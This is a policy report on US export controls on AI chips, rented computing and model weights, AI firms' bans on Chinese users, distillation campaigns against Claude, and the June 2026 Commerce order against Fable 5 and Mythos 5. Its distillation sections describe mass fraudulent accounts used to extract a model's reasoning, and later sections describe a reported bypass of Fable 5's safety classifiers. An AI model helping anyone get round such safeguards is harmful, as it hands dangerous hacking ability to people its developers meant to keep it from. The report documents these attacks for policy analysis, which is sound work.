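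| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: China rents from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: strong enforcement and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in either column. But critics argue that strict controls would themselves make Chinese production grow quickly. If Chinese production would grow slowly under the looser policy and quickly under the stricter one, the United States would have a fivefold lead either way, and American companies would have given up their Chinese sales without increasing it. Limits on machines and memory make it unlikely that faster Chinese growth would cancel the whole benefit of strict controls by 2030, which is a good reason to regard those limits as more important than the limits on chips.

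## Rented computing and model weights: the rules that moved towards the model

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy, so rented computing is the biggest unknown in estimates of China's computing power. BIS had also written a control on the model weights that such computing produces. Its rule of 19 November 2026 restricted the rentals and abolished the control on weights.

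### Why renting was legal

If a company in Shenzhen rented an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stayed in Malaysia, so there was no export to license. Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented access to the chips to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

BIS had explained its position in three advisory opinions, which answer questions from companies:

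- In January 2009 it said that a company supplying computing capacity over a network provides a service, which the export rules do not cover.
- In January 2011 it said that a cloud company's foreign staff could look after systems holding customers' controlled data without a deemed export licence, because the cloud company was not the exporter of that data.
- In November 2014 it said that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export.

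The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the conditions on hosted software: the foreign user must be unable to download it and must not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

This position made sense in 2009, when a typical cloud customer wanted to run a website. By the mid-2020s, a customer could rent enough chips to train an advanced model and then transfer the weights to its own country. Renting leaves the chips' owner with some control, since it can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in Shanghai. That is a reason to prefer that Chinese companies rent chips instead of owning them, but only if someone checks what they do with them, and a cloud company in Singapore had little reason to investigate a customer that paid well.

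In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters and cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The rules still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### Identity checks and a bill in Congress

Commerce had an earlier plan to identify foreign cloud customers. President Trump ordered the identity checks on his last full day in office, in January 2021, because hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. Three years later, Commerce proposed a rule that also covered AI. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity, and to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

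Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. It would have done little about foreign companies, such as Megaspeed, that owned their chips. Still, a company cannot restrict an online service by nationality without a check of this kind, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by amending ECRA to let the government control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed, and another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the House will have to start again.

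### How the November rule works

BIS restricted rentals without waiting for the act and without declaring remote use an export. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power, and it treats a new Chinese tenant as a new use of the chips.

Suppose a Norwegian operator has a data centre in Oslo and a company from Hangzhou wants to rent 1,000 H100s there.

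1. If the seller of the chips knows about the plan, it needs a licence before it ships them to Norway.
2. If the operator finds the tenant after the chips have arrived, the operator needs the licence. The chips do not move, but a change of use within a country counts as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.
3. If the Hangzhou company was already a tenant when BIS published the rule, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

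The operator cannot avoid the rules by buying foreign-made servers that contain American chips, because the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial if the Hangzhou company wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Oslo. The rule therefore restricts renting less than owning. The deadline is still tight, because BIS took an average of 62 days to handle an application in 2025, which would leave an operator about four weeks to prepare one.

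BIS expects to enforce the rule through the threat in the third step. It cannot easily inspect a data centre in Norway, but it can stop the operator from buying Nvidia's next generation of chips. The threat is weaker against an operator that is content with its current chips or plans to close in a few years.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The rule applies when the access a data centre provides exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses for single chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

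12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

An operator can therefore rent up to 758 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, which scores roughly 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common yardstick for a frontier training run. But DeepSeek said that the final training run for its December 2024 model, V3, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company with 758 H800s could repeat that run in about five months. The threshold therefore stops a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale cluster but still lets it rent enough chips to train a useful model.

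A tenant might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. To prevent this, BIS adds up the access across "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training a single model across ten sites would probably link them. Running separate experiments at each site might not, and Kaplan thought computing power was most needed for experiments. A company can also spread the work of answering customers' questions over unconnected sites more easily than it can spread a training run.

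### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a covered company. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that they will, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

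A chipmaker selling to a foreign data centre may not know who will rent the chips in two years. The operator signs the contracts and sends the bills, so it is much better placed to know. But the tenant may be a reseller, and the rule also covers indirect access, so the operator has to find out who its tenants' customers are.

The headquarters test looks at where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. This is easier to apply than a judgement about control, but also easier to avoid. A company that Chinese founders run from Singapore, with no Chinese parent, seems to fall outside the test. The rule on connected cars would cover such a company if Chinese citizens could control it.

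The rule also seems not to cover data centres in the United States. An American cloud company that installs chips in Virginia has not exported them, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. If that reading is right, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster there, and BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to stop it.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) explains that the tenant must use the access for nothing else and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but the same chips can train a language model at other times, and an operator may have trouble telling the difference. It also fits poorly with the government's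 five-year effort to remove a Chinese recommender system from American phones. BIS said these systems "do not pose the same national security threat", which is true of the military uses that concern it here.

### A rule that Commerce did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules and asks other departments for comments. Its press release for this one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". TechSpot reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department and others had pushed for action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months while Commerce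 stood in the way.

The dispute matters because BIS still has to decide the applications. Under case-by-case review, a reluctant agency can approve most of them, and an agency under pressure from the White House can leave them undecided.

The rule also serves as a warning to other governments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

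Early signs suggest suppliers reacted at once. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarised research by Nanos and colleagues, who counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. They also reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. The new licences for chips bound for five countries and the Megaspeed scandal may have contributed as much to these effects as the limit on renting. Delayed contracts may also go ahead once suppliers have their licences.

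Morrison Foerster objected that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. The operators of those centres could cite opinions that BIS had repeated for years.

### Weights as a controlled item

A company that has trained a model can move it much more easily than the chips it was trained on. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive.

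In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" by adding category 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) to the Commerce Control List. The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

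The AI Diffusion Rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, and closed models that were no better than the best published one, according to the rule's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS saw no point in restricting a closed model's weights when anyone could download a model as good. If a developer published a model as good as one that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^26.

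The rule divided the world into three groups and also set limits on chips:

| Where the company has its headquarters | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed within the group, under conditions | No licence needed within the group |
| Most other countries, including Poland, India and Singapore | Presumption of approval up to a national limit for 2025 to 2027, then denial | Presumption of denial |
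| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The national limit was a TPP of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and a country could double it by giving the US government assurances. Weights had no such allowance, so a company from Poland, a NATO ally, faced the same presumption of denial as one from China. This was harsh but had some logic, because a quota limits how much computing a country can do but gives little protection to weights, which a thief needs to copy only once.

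An American company could keep its own weights in a Polish data centre if the data centre met security conditions. For data centres seeking approval to receive large numbers of chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, protection against attacks on AI systems, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. Some of these guidelines also applied to storing weights.

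BIS also extended its controls to weights that had never been in the United States, using a foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If a company in Brazil trained a large enough closed model on American chips, the weights came under US jurisdiction, as did any retrained version. BIS had used the same reasoning to claim jurisdiction over the chips that TSMC made for Huawei on American machines.

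The rule also warned cloud companies that they might be aiding an illegal export if they helped a customer from outside the favoured countries train a controlled model and the customer then took the weights home. Chip buyers in the favoured countries had to promise not to rent out the chips for such training without permission. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, writing on JD Supra, BIS had to receive that promise before a shipment left if its chips had a combined TPP of more than 253 million, about 16,000 H100s.

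However, BIS let American AI companies have their permanent foreign employees work with the weights without a deemed-export licence. Without that exemption, the leading laboratories would have had to apply for licences for many of their researchers.

The threshold would have become less effective over time, because it measured the computation used in training, and better methods let developers build more capable models with less computation. By Kaplan's account, it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The exclusion for closed models no better than published ones would have narrowed the control further, because by 2026 the best published models were only months behind the best closed ones.

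### Non-enforcement, the GAO decision and removal

Many commentators say that the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It did not, but Commerce encouraged the mistake by putting the word "Rescission" in the title of its press release. The main dates are:

- 13 January 2025: the rule takes effect, but companies have until 15 May to comply with most of it.
- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it.
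- 12 May 2026: GAO decides that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule.
- 19 November 2026: BIS removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from its regulations, including 4E091.

Commerce published two versions of its announcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) pointed out that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in one and "initiated" one in the other. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress, which can then reject it. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion.

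GAO accepted half of this argument. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do in practice, so Commerce should have submitted that decision to Congress. GAO also said that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

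The decision changed little for exporters, since GAO advises Congress and cannot order an agency to enforce a rule. A company that ignored the rule was relying on a press release, much as Apple had relied on a letter from the attorney general when it kept distributing TikTok. Commerce's legal position was stronger, though, because it had suspended its own rule rather than an act of Congress.

The control on model weights, Category 4E091, was therefore still in the regulations on 12 June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign users. Commerce invoked its military-intelligence rule rather than this control, which applied to sending someone the weights. Anthropic's customers never received them.

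Parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survive. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept both an exemption for chipmaking and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The limit on rented computing depends on that reach because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

### Where export law still reaches weights

With 4E091 gone, BIS no longer lists model weights as a controlled item. But the general rules that cover almost any technology still apply to closed weights. An American company would need a licence to send them to Huawei or another company on the Entity List, to most customers in a country such as Iran, or to anyone it knew would use them for Chinese military intelligence. BIS could also send the company an is-informed letter about a particular customer.

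Almost none of this applies to published weights, because the regulations do not cover technology that is freely available. 4E091 had the same exception, so in 2025 an American company needed a licence to sell a file of weights to one customer in Warsaw but not to post the same file for the whole world. That result is strange, but the exception is reasonable, because a licence requirement cannot bring back a file that thousands of people have copied.

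Export law can still apply to work on a published model and to the chips that run it. An American engineer may need a licence to help Chinese military intelligence adapt the model, even though anyone can download it for free. If a company retrains the model and keeps the new weights private, the exception for published models probably does not cover the new version. Running a large model for many users takes advanced chips, which are subject to controls on sales and rentals. A model may not count as published if its developer allows downloads but forbids users to redistribute the files.

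### Licensing weights and free speech

To stop an American company from publishing weights, BIS would have to narrow the exception for published technology, as it has for some encryption software and for files used to make guns. The company could then argue that the rule made it get the government's permission to speak. American courts are especially hostile to such "prior restraints", which block speech before it happens instead of punishing harm afterwards.

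The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over a rule that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials unlimited discretion to refuse and lacked firm deadlines and court review. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

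Several of these complaints would apply to a licence for weights. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court, and BIS has wide discretion over what it approves. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study the model, criticise it and build on it, which is close to the purpose of a scientific paper.

The government's best reply is that weights, unlike Bernstein's code, convey almost nothing to a person until a computer runs them. A programmer can read the code line by line, but the weights are hundreds of billions of numbers. Courts have let governments regulate what a program does even when its code is also speech. A limit based on the number of operations used in training would apply regardless of what the model outputs, so the government could ask for the more lenient test that the Supreme Court applied to TikTok.

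That reply works well for the private sale of a secret file, where the buyer wants a working product and the public learns nothing, but it is much less convincing for publication. Even the lenient test forbids a rule that restricts much more speech than necessary. Chinese companies already publish models close to the frontier, so a licence requirement would silence American developers while China kept access to nearly the same ability. The government would have a better case if an American company planned to publish a model far ahead of anything already available.

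## AI companies' own bans on foreign users, and the problem of distillation

American AI companies barred Chinese customers well before the government ordered one of them to bar all foreigners. Export law did not clearly require the companies' bans, since BIS had advised that remote use of software was not an export. The companies wrote the bans into their terms of service and enforced them themselves.

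### From banned countries to banned owners

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where customers may use its API, and it may block or suspend anyone who uses the API elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan and Yemen but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

For a time, Chinese developers used the API anyway. Beijing blocked the ChatGPT app, but developers could still build products on OpenAI's models, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July (Caixin, *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries*, 2024). It gave no specific reason. Zhang's *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (2024), published in the state-run China Daily, predicted that the block would hurt some Chinese start-ups but might push them to innovate. Critics make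 the same argument about the chip controls.

A block based on location does not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic addressed this in September 2025 by refusing to serve any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such countries. A Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company therefore cannot use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. A 50-50 joint venture does not exceed the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse to serve it if its ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country.

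BIS adopted a similar ownership threshold in its Affiliates Rule later that month, but only for companies owned by firms on the Entity List. Anthropic's ban covered every majority-Chinese company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described it as the first public ban of this kind by a major American AI firm and put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions. An executive said the aim was to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic was making the denial argument about its own product, but it also had a commercial reason for the ban, because it said Chinese firms could use its models to develop competing ones.

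### Checking users, and where the checks fail

Companies check where a connection comes from, ask for a phone number and a payment card, and sometimes compare an identity document with a live image of the user's face. They can also look into who owns a business customer. Most of these checks establish where a customer is or who is paying, and few establish citizenship, so a Chinese student in London can pass them all and an American in Shanghai fails the location check. Anthropic can require proof of identity when an account looks suspicious, but this does not give it a record of every user's nationality, which it would have needed to apply the June 2026 order.

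A large grey market helps customers get around the checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who hold accounts outside China and pass on requests from customers inside it. These customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. Resellers also split one subscription among several people, and some use stolen accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning any one of them made little difference.

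Low prices suggest that the bans are weak, since an effective ban would normally make a product more expensive. According to Uren, Chinese users can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, whereas smuggled chips sell at a premium. The comparison is not exact, because some resellers cheat by substituting a cheaper model, and some can charge less because they also sell records of their customers' conversations.

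### What a copier learns from answers

Those records are valuable because of distillation, which has three basic steps:

1. The copier sends a strong model, called the teacher, a large number of questions.
2. It saves the answers and removes the bad ones.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers to the same questions.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone copying another company's model (the "teacher") gains most from the reasoning it writes out before an answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning contains every step, so the model being trained (the "student") has much more to imitate. Anthropic therefore gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's work.

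The copier does not get the original model's weights, its training data or its developers' methods. It still needs a capable model of its own to train, and the chips to train it on. It also does not get the systems that the provider runs to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warned that copied models were unlikely to keep such safeguards, though a developer can add its own.

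Volume matters because a few answers teach a student very little about how the teacher handles the next problem. It also helps the provider catch the copier. Thousands of accounts that send variations of the same question, all about one skill, do not look like ordinary customers. A single account may look quite normal, however. In spring 2026, by Anthropic's count, operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days:

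28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could easily send that many. To recognise the campaign, Anthropic had to link the accounts to one another.

### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic made three main disclosures in 2026. The first, in February, concerned the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September it published the third, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026).

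| Disclosed | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | More than 3.4 million | See above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | More than 13 million | See above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
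| September | Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

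The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the two Alibaba counts overlap. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The September disclosure also named MiniMax and the Chinese company SenseTime but gave no totals for them. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

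Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user with probable links to the Chinese army, who wanted surveillance footage of a particular person analysed. Chinese companies were therefore sending Chinese security data to the United States, whereas American officials had forced the sale of TikTok partly because they feared that Americans' data would reach China. The case is also a good example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, since Anthropic could see the requests only because they reached its servers.

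Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment about the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said distillation was common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge of using fake accounts.

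### How much of China's progress is copied

The number of exchanges shows how hard Chinese laboratories tried to copy Claude, but not how much their models improved as a result. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts, and that test scores cannot separate what a Chinese laboratory copied from what it developed itself.

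There is better independent evidence that copying is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' answers in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An earlier Reuters investigation, which MyJoyOnline published, found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had widely used distillation to build small, specialised systems. These systems need less computing power than a frontier model, so distillation may help the army more than its effect on the best Chinese models would suggest.

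Estimates of distillation's overall importance are much vaguer. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists it among several American sources of Chinese ability, along with smuggled chips and espionage, and calls its influence "plausibly significant". In a July 2026 interview with DW, Neaher credited much of one Chinese model's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Anthropic said its own experiments had produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The most informative test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied answers, which only its developer could do.

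Anthropic also argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. In its view, people see a good Chinese model and conclude that its developer innovated its way around the chip shortage, when it borrowed from an American model trained on plentiful chips. This is plausible, and a company that distills a model does need chips to use the answers it collects. But distillation is also a weakness in the controls, because if an American company sells answers worldwide, some of the benefit of its computing power reaches people who cannot buy the chips.

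### Washington's response

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers of their models accountable. Uren was unimpressed that it had promised only to explore such measures.

The government went further in September, when *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model misleading, because it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

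The advisory gives the companies' accusations useful official support, but it bases its "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which do not establish how much the campaigns contributed. Some details are also wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3.

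The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altering the answers could make them less useful to copiers, but a company that mistakes an honest customer for a copier would give that customer worse answers without saying so. The practice also gives foreigners a reason to distrust American models, much as American officials distrust Chinese ones.

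Fraud and the use of stolen payment cards are already crimes, but the people involved are harder to punish because most of them are probably in China. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers penalise the laboratories, noting that Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States. An Entity List entry might not stop remote use, and the administration had held back its planned listing of DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid provoking Beijing, according to Uren.

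### Fair use or theft

American AI companies trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without the authors' permission. They defend this as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI on this point in its dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. It called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that requiring licences for everything would help foreign rivals. The agencies' advisory followed eight days later. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argued that Washington could not call training on unlicensed work fair use and distillation a malicious attack.

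SCSP replies that a developer may distil a model with permission, and that the offence is using deception to get around the provider's controls. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that American companies also build products on Chinese models, but the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use.

This is a good answer to anyone who defends fake accounts and stolen cards, but a weaker defence of the companies' general position, since many authors never authorised the use of their work either. American law generally gives no copyright to text that a machine writes without a human author, so a novelist may have a stronger copyright claim against an AI company than the company has against someone who copies its model's output. The company's case rests mainly on fraud and broken terms of service, so it is weaker against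 a laboratory that buys conversation records from a reseller and may never have agreed to the terms.

### What the private bans achieved

The bans ended open, dependable access for Chinese businesses. A company in Shanghai can still reach Claude through a reseller, but building a product on an account that might disappear the next day would be risky. Losing an account matters much less to a laboratory that is collecting answers, because it needs the account only long enough to save them. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

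Safeguards on a particular model seem to have worked better than the bans on users. Anthropic said that Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5 but gave up because the model's protections spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. A company that strengthens its defences can therefore push copiers towards competitors, and its ban on Chinese customers achieves little if another company's comparable model is easier to reach.

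## The June 2026 order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to refuse all foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic had banned Chinese-owned companies in 2025, but that was its own decision. The order lasted 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls to stop people from using an AI model, and no court decided whether it had the legal power to do so.

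### From Mythos Preview to the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it only through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations find and repair flaws in their own systems before hackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first 12 partners were American technology and financial companies, and that about 40 American software companies followed.

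Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the longer list had already damaged trust. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next release.

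That release came on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

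The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quoted its main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The demand covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

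### The way back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or public bodies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

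This changed the test from nationality to employer. A Canadian engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but one at a bank in Toronto could not.

Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

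### Two accounts of the same day

Administration officials presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the White House's work on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported his claim that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico his colleagues had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Lawfare noted that another official said the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and the company had declined.

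Anthropic's warnings make this account more persuasive. The company had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. If the safeguards failed completely, anyone with a subscription would have something close to Mythos 5. Sacks thought the bypass already gave users a working cyber weapon. Officials who had known about it for a day could reasonably prefer to stop the service before studying the problem.

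Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release, and none had found a general method for unlocking the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could rule out every bypass, so the same standard would stop almost all new frontier models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

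After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Officials described hours of pleading, while a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign of concern about exporting Fable. Both accounts could be true if all the pleading took place on the Friday.

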